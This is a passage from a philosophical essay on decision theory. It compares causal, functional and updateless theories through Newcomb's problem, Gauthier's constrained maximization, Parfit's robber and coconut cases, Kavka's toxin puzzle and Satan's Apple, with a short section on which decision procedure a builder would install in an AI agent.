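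Some supporters of FDT reject this objection. They deny that the standard for choosing well could differ between a person and a machine that somebody built. The rules of arithmetic are the same for people and calculators, even though they work out sums differently. Building an agent to make a decision also resembles planning for oneself, because a person who improves her own reasoning habits hands later decisions to someone she has partly designed.

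All this seems right, but a defender of R_CDT doesn't need to distinguish brains from machines. We can ask whether a choice was rational, and whether it was a good idea to have the agent choose that way, for both people and programs. The table at the start of this section would be the same if the builder were a mother and the agent her daughter.

The same supporters argue more convincingly that they, too, are looking for a criterion. The "functional" in FDT refers to which output an agent gives for each input, however the agent arrives at it. So critics can't reject the theory just by saying that it answers an engineer's question. R_UDT and R_CDT are rival answers to the philosopher's question, and the builder's argument is one attempt to decide between them.

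### Whether to test acts or theories

Greene's attempt to connect success and rationality is more developed. If his imaginary experiments ought to vary the agent's decision theory and not her act, something like the bridge premise follows.

Greene compares decision theorists to engineers when they invent theories and to scientists when they test them. He wants them to look at results first and work out the principles afterwards. His model is the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people to name "heads" or "tails", with a prize if a partner in another room named the same side. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either side, and players who choose at random match half the time. People do better than that because a large majority say "heads". If 80% of them do, two strangers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Schelling concluded that players need some rule to beat chance,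 and that the best rule they can find is rational, however they found it.

The example supports looking at results, but it doesn't favour testing theories over testing acts. A follower of CDT who expects her partner to say "heads" would say it too, because that makes her more likely to win.

Greene's main argument is that it is odd to regard an agent's rationality as a hindrance. Weak abilities, false beliefs and bad luck can all keep people from getting what they want. He suggests that among agents who have the same goals and don't differ in these ways, those who do best should be the most rational. In Newcomb's problem, those are the agents whose theory recommends one-boxing.

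A causal decision theorist will point out that the agents in this experiment are still offered different amounts of money. One-boxers usually choose with $1,001,000 in front of them and two-boxers with $1,000. If the experimenter makes the amounts equal, two-boxers finish $1,000 ahead. Greene would refuse to equalize the amounts because the agents' theories caused the difference, and an experiment on theories should count all their effects. That is good experimental practice if the aim is to test theories, but we still need the bridge premise to infer from such a test which choices are rational.

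Greene comes close to conceding this. He says that people who test acts believe the rational act is necessarily the one that works best in the problem at hand, while people who test theories believe it is necessarily the one recommended by the theory that works best there. The second belief is the bridge premise applied to one problem at a time. Greene restates this premise when he says that the ultimate justification for adopting the theory-testing perspective is that theories are the proper thing to vary.

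Greene has other arguments for it, including one about agents with little time or computing power. An act has the same effects whatever thinking led to it, so an experiment on acts can't show how a slow reasoner ought to think. That requires comparing procedures, and Greene would like to use the same method for ideal agents as for limited ones. This would be tidier, but people who separate criteria from procedures already expect to use two methods. They would say that the research on limited agents is about procedures and the debate over Newcomb's problem is about the criterion.

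Another consideration comes from the story in which Death predicts whether an agent will go to Damascus or Aleppo and waits for her there. As soon as she settles on one city, she has reason to think that the other would be safer, so an experiment on her acts gives an answer that keeps changing. In a version by Ahmed, she can pay $1 to let a coin decide, and Death can't predict the coin. Half of the people who pay survive, while nearly everyone else dies. If survival is worth $1,000,000 and Death is right 99% of the time about people who don't use the coin, a theory that recommends paying is worth

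0.5 × $1,000,000 − $1 = $499,999

and a theory that doesn't is worth only $10,000. Yet going to Aleppo because of a coin seems to cause exactly what going there without one would have caused, apart from the lost dollar. Greene suggests that anyone who is sure that paying is rational may have to give up the idea that rationality depends on what acts cause.

This is a better argument than the one from Newcomb's problem, because many people who favour two-boxing will think that the agent should pay. But Greene describes a way out, which draws on later work by Joyce. An agent who thinks it through will find the two cities tied, so her real choice is between a predictable way of breaking the tie and an unpredictable one. Choosing the coin lowers the chance that she ends up where Death is, so it is the better act by CDT's standard. Running a procedure is itself something she does, just as a builder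 writes code.

Greene's experiments therefore give the bridge premise some support, mainly from the idea that being rational shouldn't hold anyone back. They don't prove it, because someone who believes R_CDT can consistently deny that theories are the thing to test. Defenders of CDT who insist that a decision theory must assess acts one at a time have also chosen what to vary, and they can't show that this choice is correct just by pointing out that writing code and taking boxes are separate acts.

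### The exchange of 2026

In June 2026 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog restated the objection in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* and set off another round of debate. He says that decision theories are about which decisions are wise, not about which dispositions are good to have or how to program an AI. In one of his examples, a predictor blackmails only people who would pay him $100. Critics of FDT can agree that it is better to be disposed to refuse, but they hold that once someone faces the threat and can save her life from ruin for $100, it is rational to pay. He thinks that defending refusal by pointing to the benefits of the disposition assumes that acting on a beneficial disposition is always rational.

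Like MacAskill, he complains that each theory does best by its own measure of utility. This complaint is fair against anyone who says without qualification that FDT wins. It is weaker against the builder's calculation, because followers of all three theories agree about which agent to write if the predictor will read the finished code.

Much of the essay argues that FDT has no content, since nobody has explained when two physical systems run the same algorithm or what else would be different if an algorithm returned a different answer. Supporters of FDT can respond by building a version that doesn't depend on a general explanation. This pragmatic agent starts with the act that CDT recommends. It then looks for parts of the world that probably mirror its own decision process, such as a simulation of itself, using the ordinary methods programmers use to check that two programs do the same thing.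 If it can get a higher expected value than the causal act offers by treating its choice as also determining what the simulation does, it chooses on that basis. Otherwise it follows CDT.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability s that the predictor ran a perfect simulation of it, and that otherwise its choice tells it nothing about what is in box B. If he ran the simulation, one-boxing gains $999,000. If he didn't, it loses $1,000. The expected gain is

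s × $999,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000 = s × $1,000,000 − $1,000

so the agent takes one box whenever s is above 0.1%. If the predictor instead relied on a gene that the choice can't alter, the agent finds nothing that mirrors its reasoning and takes both boxes.

This gives a builder a definite procedure to install, although finding the mirrors might be very hard outside simple cases. It doesn't answer the main objection, because Bentham's Bulldog could recommend the procedure to engineers and still think the agent chooses irrationally when it leaves the $1,000.

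In July 2026, Elias Schmied proposed in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* that supporters of FDT accept the objection but still make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed oneself to. Someone who has made this commitment and is later rescued from the desert will pay the driver, even if she thinks paying is irrational, because she is no longer the kind of person who would walk away. Decision theory would then study which choices are rational, and commitment theory would study when to make one's future self choose irrationally.

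Commitment theory amounts to the builder's advice without the bridge premise, addressed to people who have to build themselves. Schmied calls the general commitment tautologically good, but this needs more argument, because whether a commitment "would have been good" depends on what the person is supposed to have known at the time, which he leaves for later research. Someone who commits herself today on causal grounds also gets only Son of CDT, which ignores predictions made before she did so. Schmied replies that this hardly matters for human beings, since nobody has been predicting them closely enough for it to make a difference.

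He prefers his proposal to Global CDT because it keeps a single principle instead of giving separate verdicts on acts, characters and rules. He also thinks Global CDT fails in a counterfactual mugging where the coin was always bound to land tails. Once the agent has seen the result, no disposition can earn her anything from heads, so assessing dispositions by what they can still cause gives her no reason to be disposed to pay.

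Schmied offers his framing as a compromise both sides could accept, though he does not think it is ultimately right. It would let critics keep their use of the word "rational" while supporters keep the behaviour they favour. But supporters who mainly want to understand what rationality is would have to give up the claim they care about most.

Schmied quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who suspects that much of the quarrel is a "semantic disagreement" about what decision theory is for and what words like "right" mean. If so, the two sides could agree about every builder and every agent and still use "rational" differently. This explanation fits the arguments over which agent to build, where the two sides already agree about much. It fits less well when someone facing two full boxes asks what to do, because the two sides give her different advice. One side tells her to take one box.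 The other tells her that it was good to be someone who would take one, but that taking both is better now.

### What changes for someone building an AI system

If an agent will face predictors that read its finished code, its builder does not need to resolve this dispute, because she should build a one-boxer under both R_CDT and R_UDT. Under both, she should also build the agent to cooperate with copies made from its finished code. Even a philosopher who is convinced that two-boxing is rational has no reason to want P_CDT installed in such a system.

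The criteria give different advice only when the builder's code is correlated with something it doesn't cause, such as a prediction someone has already made or a similar system that a similar builder wrote elsewhere. A builder who expects many such cases needs a view about which criterion is correct, or at least about which correlations should matter to her.

There is another difference if the agent can revise its own way of choosing. Suppose the builder installs one-boxing, but the agent later studies decision theory, becomes convinced of R_CDT and starts to act on it. After the prediction, R_CDT gives it a reason to take both boxes. A good predictor will see this coming, so the builder loses the money even though she wrote a one-boxer. If the agent changes its mind in this way with probability e, and the predictor is right 99% of the time whether it changes its mind or not, its value is

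(1 − e) × $990,000 + e × $11,000 = $990,000 − $979,000 × e

A 10% chance that the agent changes its mind costs its builder $97,900 in expectation. A builder who believes R_CDT therefore wants an agent that won't act on the criterion she accepts. One who believes R_UDT can tell her agent the theory, because acting on it leads to the same choices as the code she wrote.

Neither builder is likely to give an agent a textbook theory. MacAskill points out that he doesn't follow CDT, EDT or FDT himself, and that no human brain could do the calculations from moment to moment. People mostly use rough rules. They only occasionally try to work out an expected value, and then for only a few of the vast number of options. MacAskill expects that what we should code into an AI will be far messier than any of the three theories, and will depend on the system's computing power and the situations it will face.

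## Whether a good disposition makes its acts rational

A person who trains herself to keep promises gives herself a disposition, a settled tendency to choose in a certain way, much as a programmer gives one to a machine. People who separate a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure say that she may train herself rationally and still act irrationally when she keeps a costly promise. They would be wrong if the following principle were true:

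*If it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it.*

This principle would come close to establishing the bridge premise. The builder wants what her agent wants, so a disposition she has good reason to install is usually one the agent would have had good reason to acquire if it had been able to. The principle then implies that the resulting acts are rational too.

David Gauthier defended a principle of this kind from 1975 onwards, most fully in his book *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He wanted to show that self-interested people can have reason to keep their agreements even when they would gain by cheating. Derek Parfit thought the principle was false.

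### The constrained maximizer

Gauthier's opponent is the Foole, a character in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* who makes agreements when he gains by making them and keeps them only when he gains by keeping them. Gauthier calls such a person a straightforward maximizer. A constrained maximizer keeps agreements with people she expects to keep theirs, even if she could gain by cheating them.

*Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff 1993) quotes Gauthier's definition, under which she cooperates only if two conditions are met. First, she considers an arrangement only if she would do at least as well if everyone followed it as if everyone went their own way, and if it gives her roughly what a fair bargain would. Second, she carries out her share only if she expects this to bring her more than she would get if nobody cooperated, given how likely the others are to do their part.

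In the dilemma used earlier, each side gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other side 0. If she thinks her partner will cooperate with probability c, cooperating is worth 2c to her. She therefore cooperates only if c is above one half, and she defects against a known straightforward maximizer. Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, explains that Gauthier also wants her to refuse deals that leave her only slightly better off than no deal. If people knew she would accept such deals, they would offer her nothing better.

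Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. If everyone can see everyone else's disposition, a straightforward maximizer always gets 1, because nobody will cooperate with him. A constrained maximizer gets 2 with other constrained maximizers and 1 with everyone else, for an average of 1 + r. The Foole would do better still if he could cheat people who cooperated with him, but they can see his disposition and won't cooperate.

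### When the disposition pays

Gauthier calls real people translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. He uses two further probabilities. When two constrained maximizers meet, p is the probability that they recognise each other and cooperate. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one, q is the probability that the straightforward maximizer recognises her disposition while she fails to recognise his, so that he exploits her.

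Each of them gets 1 if nothing special happens. The constrained maximizer gains an extra 1 if she meets one of her own kind and they recognise each other, which has probability rp. She loses 1 if someone exploits her, which has probability (1 − r)q. The straightforward maximizer gains an extra 2 if he exploits someone, which has probability rq. Their expected payoffs are:

- constrained maximizer: 1 + rp − (1 − r)q
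- straightforward maximizer: 1 + 2rq

The first is greater when rp > (1 + r)q, or

p/q > 1 + 1/r

Suppose that half the population are constrained maximizers, that they recognise each other 80% of the time, and that straightforward maximizers exploit them 20% of the time. Then p/q is 4, which is above the threshold of 3. A constrained maximizer expects 1 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 1.3, and a straightforward maximizer expects 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. If only a fifth of the population are constrained maximizers, the threshold rises to 6, and a constrained maximizer expects 1.00 while a straightforward maximizer expects 1.08. With these recognition rates, constrained maximizers do better only if they make up more than a third of the population.

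Gauthier's general condition, as Esmaeili reports it, sets the exploited person's payoff at 0 and the exploiter's at 1, with u′ for mutual defection and u″ for mutual cooperation:

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)]

The first term compares what a cheat gains with what cooperation gains. The second term is the cost of being open to exploitation, which grows as cooperators become rarer. (Setting u′ to 1/3 and u″ to 2/3 gives the simpler formula above.)

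Gauthier leaves out cases in which one constrained maximizer misjudges another and cheats her by accident. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds these cases and finds a different fault in the argument. The argument can settle which disposition a single newcomer should choose if she is joining a population of people who simply follow rules. The right choice is much less clear if everyone is choosing a disposition strategically at the same time, because r then depends on what they all choose. In the example, people should become constrained maximizers if they expect r to be above one third, but not if they expect it to be lower. Either expectation would prove correct if everyone shared it.

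The philosopher Holly Smith raised another difficulty in 1991. Suppose two constrained maximizers can see each other's dispositions perfectly, and each will cooperate if and only if the other will. They act as they are disposed to whether both cooperate or both defect. So p might be low even when dispositions are fully visible.

Smith also objected to Gauthier's step from the benefits of having the disposition to the rationality of acting on it. Gauthier holds, as Greene quotes him, that a disposition is rational if and only if someone who has it can expect her choices to bring her at least as much utility as she would get with any other disposition. He infers that an act is rational if it expresses a rational disposition, even if another act would have brought her more utility. Smith and Parfit both denied that this follows.

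### The man and the robber

Parfit's best-known example comes from his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and he retells it in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001). A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. Giving in might not save them, because the robber may kill the whole family anyway to avoid being caught. The man has a drug that will briefly make him very irrational. If he takes it, threats will no longer work on him and he won't be able to call the police, so the robber will have less reason to kill anyone.

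Taking the drug is plainly rational. But while the drug is working, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Parfit accepts that it is in the man's interests to be in this state and that it was rational for him to cause it, but he denies that what the man does in this state is therefore rational.

Gauthier first replied that the crazy acts are useful because they convince the robber that threats are pointless. Parfit then changed the story so that the robber watches the man take the drug and already knows how it works, which means the acts only do harm. Gauthier was still willing to call them rational, because they come from the best disposition to have in that situation. Parfit found this very hard to believe. On Gauthier's view, the man would be acting rationally even if he burned the manuscripts precisely because he thought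 it irrational to do so.

Gauthier also said that he and Parfit were using "rational" as a technical term, and that our intuitions about the word therefore don't count against him. Parfit answered that he was using it in its ordinary sense. He added that Gauthier can't claim to have corrected our ordinary ideas about rationality if he has only given the word a new meaning.

A better reply would apply the principle only to ways of deliberating. The drug stops the man from weighing his reasons properly, rather than giving him a new way to weigh them. This reply would deal with the robber case, but Parfit has another case that involves no drug.

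Two people live on a desert island, and neither can hide what he is like. One regularly threatens to set off a bomb that would kill them both, hoping to make the other his slave. The other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats. This is a good bet, but one day, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If the second man ignores this threat, he will die.

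Parfit considers three versions of Gauthier's principle. On version A, it is rational to act on a disposition if one acquired it in the reasonable belief that it would make one's life go better. On version B, one must still have reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better, counting past and future together. On version C, one must have reason to believe that having it is making one's life go better now. They lead to different acts:

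| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A promise he could now secretly break at a profit | keep it | keep it | break it |
| The coconut threat | refuse and die | hand it over | hand it over |
| The coconut threat, if ignoring threats once saved his life | refuse and die | refuse and die | hand it over |

Gauthier first accepted version A, including its result in the coconut case, and later moved to version B. In the last row, Parfit supposes that a rescue party has just landed, so the man would soon be free if he handed over the coconut. He asks why the man should die for a disposition merely because it helped him in the past. Version C avoids this objection, but Parfit argues that it no longer supports keeping promises. Being trustworthy helps people while they negotiate an agreement, but once they have to keep it, they might do better to lose the disposition just long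 enough to cheat.

A builder who installs the ex ante best policy relies on something close to version A. If ignoring every threat gave the agent the best prospects, she would want it to refuse even in the coconut case.

### Whether a false theory can recommend a true one

Gauthier originally argued from the standard view that an act is rational if it can be expected to be best for the agent. By that standard, he said, people should instead believe that acts are rational when they come from the best dispositions, because they will do better if they believe this. He concluded that the new view is correct.

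Parfit reports an objection from the philosopher Shelly Kagan that the argument fails whether or not the standard view is true. If the standard view is true, the new one is false, because the two are incompatible. If the standard view is false, it doesn't matter what it implies we should believe.

The same objection applies to anyone who tries to refute CDT by pointing out that a CDT follower would build a one-boxer. The follower's calculation may show that CDT doesn't recommend itself, but it can't establish that UDT is true if the only reason to trust the calculation is that it is correct according to CDT.

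Gauthier later argued for his view without starting from the standard one. Parfit thinks Gauthier still needed to explain why a belief that benefits us should be true. Gauthier himself imagined a demon who rewards people for certain beliefs about rationality, and agreed that those beliefs might be false. In Parfit's example, the demon rewards people for believing that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie. These people would have a practical reason to acquire the belief but no evidence for it.

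### The toxin puzzle

In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka published a case in which the reward depends on an intention. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If she has the intention at midnight, she will have the money by morning, and she is free to change her mind about drinking the toxin.

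A million dollars is well worth a day's illness, so she has an excellent reason to form the intention. But by tomorrow afternoon, drinking will do nothing except make her ill. If she knows that she is rational and will then have no reason to drink, it is hard to see how she can sincerely intend to. Kavka held that intentions depend on reasons for acting, and that a reward for intending is not a reason for drinking.

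Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, thinks she should form the intention and drink. He imagines that she could instead spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a timer set to release the toxin in the morning. If the billionaire would accept this as proof of her intention, the money would be worth a bad night and a day's illness. Gauthier argues that making up her mind to drink is better, since it gets her the same money without the night on the couch. His opponents can agree that it is better and still call drinking irrational.

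Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, denies that straightforward maximizers do badly in Kavka's puzzle. Their best option before midnight is to intend to drink the toxin, and their best option after midnight is to drop that intention. This works if someone can have an intention that she expects to drop, perhaps with the help of a hypnotist who makes her forget her plan. But if intending to drink involves believing that she will drink, as Gauthier assumes, a clear-headed person can't have such an intention.

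Greene contrasts the toxin puzzle with a version in which the billionaire pays if he predicts at midnight that the agent will drink the toxin. This version is the transparent Newcomb problem with a day's illness in place of the $1,000. Followers of CDT are likely to lose the million in it even if they can form any intention they like.

People meet small versions of this problem too. In Greene's example, someone who usually runs four laps of the park can't face it today, so she tries to get herself out of the door by promising herself she will run only three. The promise works only if she believes it. If she foresees that after three laps she will judge it best to run the fourth, she may not go running at all.

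### Threats that fail

Kavka had already written about intentions of this sort in a 1978 article on nuclear deterrence. A country may be able to prevent an attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, even though retaliating after an attack would be pointless slaughter. Kavka thought it could be right to form this intention but wrong to act on it. A rational and good person might then be unable to form it without first corrupting herself.

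In 1984 Gauthier drew the opposite conclusion, that if adopting a policy of deterrence is rational, so is retaliating when deterrence fails. David Lewis agreed that intending to retaliate might be rational but denied that retaliating would be. Gauthier replied that someone who accepts a policy can't consistently reject the acts it requires.

Parfit answers that the policy's success doesn't require those acts. The intention to retaliate deters the enemy, and if it works, nobody retaliates. People do have to carry out their promises, but even then the benefit comes from being trustworthy, and the costly acts are an unwelcome side effect. One can accept a policy without thinking that its side effects are good in themselves.

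This is more convincing for the toxin puzzle than for cases involving an accurate predictor of acts. When the billionaire pays for an intention to drink the toxin, someone might have the intention and then not drink. But if he pays only people he correctly predicts will drink, nobody can get the million without becoming ill. Drinking still doesn't cause the payment, but the policy can't succeed without it, so it is odd to call drinking a mere side effect of the policy.

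### Gauthier's revised test

By 1994 Gauthier had changed his mind about deterrence. *Assure and Threaten* starts from a story adapted from David Hume about two farmers. One needs help with her harvest next week, and her neighbour will need help a week later. He will help her only if she sincerely assures him that she will help him in return. She plans to sell her farm and move to Florida straight after the harvest, so she has nothing to fear from breaking her word. Suppose harvesting alone is worth 5 to her, exchanging help is worth 8, and taking his help without returning it is worth 10.

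If she thinks she will have most reason to break her word, she can't sincerely give it, so she harvests alone and gets 5. Gauthier concludes that she has misunderstood her reasons. On his view, her best overall course of action is to give a sincere assurance and keep it, and this gives her sufficient reason to keep it when the time comes.

Gauthier also rejects "rational irrationality", the idea that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. People who defend this idea often compare acts with beliefs, which can be useful and still false. Gauthier replies that beliefs can be judged by whether they are true, however people form them, but that there is no comparable standard for single acts. He would judge ways of deliberating by all the results of using them, including the opportunities they open up, and then judge acts by whether good deliberation supports them. A follower of CDT will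 say that single acts can be judged by their expected effects. Gauthier admits that this position is consistent, but he prefers his own because rational people who follow it don't have to get around their own rationality.

Gauthier does not want people to keep every commitment. Someone might promise to meet a friend tomorrow no matter what, forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview. He would have her compare how well she can expect her life to go if she keeps to the plan with how well it would have gone if she had never made any such commitment. She should keep to the plan if that is at least as good, and otherwise do whatever is best for her now.

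The comparison is with making no commitment, not with the best commitment she could have made. Suppose she offers $100 for something worth more than that to her, then learns that the seller would have taken $50. She should still pay $100. If she were willing to back out of any deal she could have improved on, sellers who knew this would not trade with her.

In the harvest case she compares 8 with 5 and returns the help, even though she could get 10 by leaving. Gauthier's test gives a different result for a threat. In another of his stories, two farmers maintain a lane together, and one plans to stop because he knows the other needs the lane and will look after it anyway. She threatens to let it fall into ruin if he stops. Suppose sharing the work is worth 8 to her, doing it alone is worth 5, and having no usable lane is worth 0. If he stops anyway, carrying out the threat gives her 0, and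 she would have had 5 without making it, so by Gauthier's test she should back down. If she can foresee this, she can't sincerely make the threat.

A builder would install a different disposition. Suppose the neighbour can tell whether the threat is sincere, and gives in to sincere threats with probability s. An agent that makes the threat and carries it out if the neighbour refuses then has an expected payoff of 8s, which is more than 5 whenever s is above 62.5%. When s is 90%, the expected payoff is 7.2, even counting the one time in ten when the agent ruins its own lane.

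Gauthier found that some assurances fail in the same way. Suppose exchanging help will be worth 8 to the first farmer with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2, and she will find out which only after her neighbour has helped her. An unconditional assurance is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 to her, which is more than the 5 she gets without an exchange. But if she is unlucky, keeping her word leaves her with 0, and by Gauthier's test she should break it. So the only promise she can sincerely make is to help if she is lucky. Her neighbour gets 10 if she returns his help, 0 if she doesn't, and 9 if he never helps her. Her conditional promise is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to him, which is less than 9, so he turns it down and she is left with 5.

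The same test can be applied to the cases from earlier in the argument, supposing that the agent committed herself in advance:

| Plan | If she keeps to it now | If she had never committed herself | Gauthier's test | The builder's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return the neighbour's help | 8 | 5 | keep | keep |
| Pay the driver after the rescue | alive, $1,000 poorer | probably dead | keep | keep |
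| Drink the toxin | $1,000,000 and a day's illness | nothing | keep | keep |
| Return the help after bad luck | 0 | 5 | drop | keep |
| Carry out the failed threat (s = 0.9) | 0 | 5 | drop | keep |
| Pay Omega after tails | −$100 | $0 | drop | keep |

In the last three rows, the agent has learned that her gamble failed. Gauthier thinks she should take this into account, because otherwise she would persist in a plan she now knows has made her life worse. Under UDT she would keep to the plan, because it was the best by her prior probabilities. Gauthier's revised view therefore supports the builder's argument in Parfit's hitchhiker but not in counterfactual mugging.

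He argues that carrying out some failed threats is still rational because of the general policy behind them. Suppose the farmer makes ten threats like the one about the lane and nine succeed. Each success leaves her 3 better off than doing the work alone, and carrying out the failed threat leaves her 5 worse off, so the policy gains her 22 overall. Dropping the policy now would be incompatible with having sincerely adopted it, and she is still better off than if she had never had it, so he concludes that she should carry out the failed threat.

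This does not extend to what Gauthier calls apocalyptic threats, where carrying out a single failed threat would lose the agent more than the whole policy gains. If a threat brings a gain of 3 with probability 0.99 and a loss of 100 with probability 0.01, its expected value is 2.97 − 1 = 1.97. A builder might give an agent the disposition to make the threat and carry it out, but Gauthier's rational agent could not sincerely make it.

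Parfit's complaint about version B also applies to the appeal to policies. The nine successes are over, and the farmer will keep what she gained from them whether or not she ruins her lane. Gauthier accepts that no account of reasons can make a person's acts look best from every point in her life. He wants to give some weight to how things look when she acts and some to the commitments that made her better off, and he calls his account only a beginning.

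### Whether intentions are reasons

John Broome objects to the weight that Gauthier gives to commitments. In a 2001 essay, he argued that intending to do something is not itself a reason to do it. If it were, people could create reasons for foolish acts just by deciding to perform them. There is something wrong with a person who neither acts on her intention nor gives it up, but she can put this right by giving it up.

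In his example, as Greene retells it, a shepherd leading her flock through a narrow pass meets a wolf. If the wolf attacks, it will probably catch only a scrawny sheep, but half the flock will die of fright or fall over a cliff. Both would do better if the wolf let the flock through and the shepherd then handed over her juiciest lamb. The wolf can tell what she intends. Once the flock is safe, however, she no longer needs the wolf's goodwill, and on Broome's account her earlier intention gives her no reason to hand over the lamb.

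Gauthier could agree that intentions don't create reasons on their own. His test allows the shepherd to abandon a foolish commitment, but it supports keeping this one because saving half her flock at the loss of one lamb leaves her better off than if she had never made it. Given Broome's point, he still needs to explain why a benefit she has already received should count in favour of an act that can no longer affect it. If she has no reason to hand over the lamb, and knows this while she is still in the pass, she can't sincerely intend to hand it over, and the wolf will attack.

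## Choosing as an earlier self would have planned

The shepherd could save her flock if, while still in the pass, she could make it impossible for herself to keep the lamb. An agent that can bind itself, meaning irrevocably commit now to a future course of action, can fix its later choices much as a builder would. Most agents can't do this, so several philosophers have proposed that an agent should do whatever an earlier self planned, or would have bound it to do. An agent that follows such a theory judges its choices from a builder's standpoint, even if nobody built it.

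### Satan's Apple

Binding can matter even where nobody predicts anything. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. Nothing bad happens unless she takes infinitely many, in which case she has to leave the Garden of Eden. She wants above all to stay, and after that to eat as much apple as she can.

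In Meacham's version, the first piece is half the apple and is worth 1/2 to Eve, the second is half of what remains and is worth 1/4, and so on. Expulsion is worth −10 to her. Satan offers the first piece after one minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so he has offered every piece by the end of two minutes.

Suppose Eve can't bind herself and is sure that taking one piece won't affect which others she takes. When Satan offers the first piece, there are two possibilities:

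- She will take finitely many of the others. Taking this one gains her 1/2, and she still stays in Eden.
- She will take infinitely many of the others. She will have to leave anyway, and taking this one still gains her 1/2.

Taking the piece is better either way. The same reasoning applies to every later piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. Refusing every piece would have left her with 0, and taking only the first hundred would have given her almost the whole apple. A follower of EDT reasons the same way if she also thinks taking one piece is no evidence about whether she will take the others.

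Satan's reasoning fails if Eve has to choose all her pieces at once. Arguments like his usually work because people have finitely many options. If someone has a finite wardrobe and their green trousers improve any outfit, they should wear the trousers, because there must be a best outfit and it must include them. But Eve has no best selection, since she can always add one more piece to a finite one. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she needn't take a piece just because taking it is better whatever else she does, and that she should pick some large finite number of pieces.

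A builder writing a program for Eve also settles all of Eve's choices at once. The builder might write "take the first hundred pieces and stop", or choose a thousand instead. Premise 1 needs a small amendment here, because there is no best policy ex ante, only policies that come closer and closer to a value of 1.

If Eve could bind herself before the first offer, she would be in the builder's position. If she can't, planning to stop after a million pieces doesn't help, because the next piece will still be worth having when Satan offers it. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that Eve is then rationally required to take every piece, even though she knows what will happen if she does.

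Arntzenius and colleagues make this easier to accept by replacing Eve with an infinite series of advisors, who sit in separate cubicles and care only about her. Each decides about one piece. Advisor 37 can't influence the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37, and the others should recommend taking theirs. If he thinks the advisors are alike, his refusing would be evidence that the others refuse too. A follower of EDT would count this as a reason to refuse, but Arntzenius and colleagues don't, because they are causal decision theorists.

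They think nobody in either story chose irrationally. They reject any standard for a series of choices beyond those for each individual choice, because people face only one decision at a time. Eve lacks the useful ability to bind herself, but they don't consider this a defect in her rationality: "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind."

The ability would also have to be extremely reliable. If Eve bound herself to stop but kept an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, she would still take infinitely many pieces with probability 1.

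*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* treats the story as an example of a general pattern in which an endless series of apparently sensible choices leads to a result far worse than the steps along the way suggest. People like Eve can be led through a series of trades that leaves them worse off, much like someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but Eve's preferences have no obvious fault.

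### Whether a missing ability excuses a theory

Meacham generalises this defence of standard decision theory. According to his Binding Principle, a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if the result arises only for agents who can't bind themselves.

He distinguishes two possible meanings of "can bind themselves". An agent might have extra options, each leading directly to the outcome that some plan would have produced, or she might have the willpower to carry out whatever she plans. The principle requires the first meaning. Willpower alone doesn't help followers of CDT or EDT, because they would stop following their theory if they carried out a plan it forbids.

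The principle would excuse a lot. In a case Meacham takes from Reed Richter, a man stands halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, knowing that Death has predicted where he will go and is waiting there. Each city is an hour away, night falls in five hours, and jackals will eat anyone still in the desert after dark. The man chooses his route one step at a time. As he nears a city, he grows more confident that Death is there, so if he follows CDT, he turns back towards the other. After four hours of this, he hurries to whichever city is nearer. If he could commit himself at the start, he would walk straight to one of them and spend his last hours in a tavern.

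| Case | Theory | Result without binding | Result with binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satan's Apple | CDT or EDT | −9 | nearly 1 |
| Damascus or Aleppo | CDT | four hours wasted | no time wasted |
| Transparent Newcomb | EDT | usually $1,000 | usually $1,000,000 |
| Ten baseball bets | EDT | −$7 | $7 |
| Newcomb's problem, predicted before the agent's birth | CDT | usually $1,000 | usually $1,000 |

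Under this principle, every result is excusable except the one in the last row. Someone who accepts it can no longer answer "why ain'cha rich?" by pointing out that followers of EDT end up poor too, because that happens only when they can't bind themselves. This is awkward for Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal decision theorists.

Meacham rejects the principle because adding binding options to a problem produces a different problem. The claim that Eve would have been fine if she could have bound herself is about another situation, so it doesn't make the advice any better in the one she is in. He compares this with defending CDT by saying that the traveller should let an unpredictable device choose his city. Such a device would help the traveller, but we can't infer from this what he should do without one.

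Meacham does accept a similar excuse. If no decision rule could avoid a bad result without binding, the result wouldn't count against any particular rule. So the question is whether some rule does avoid it without binding.

Greene also thinks it is misleading to say that Eve suffers for being unable to bind herself, just as it is misleading to say that Newcomb's predictor punishes people for being rational, since Satan's condition concerns only how many pieces she takes. He thinks that anyone who judges rationality by single acts should accept the bad result, as in Newcomb's problem.

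### Cohesive decision theory

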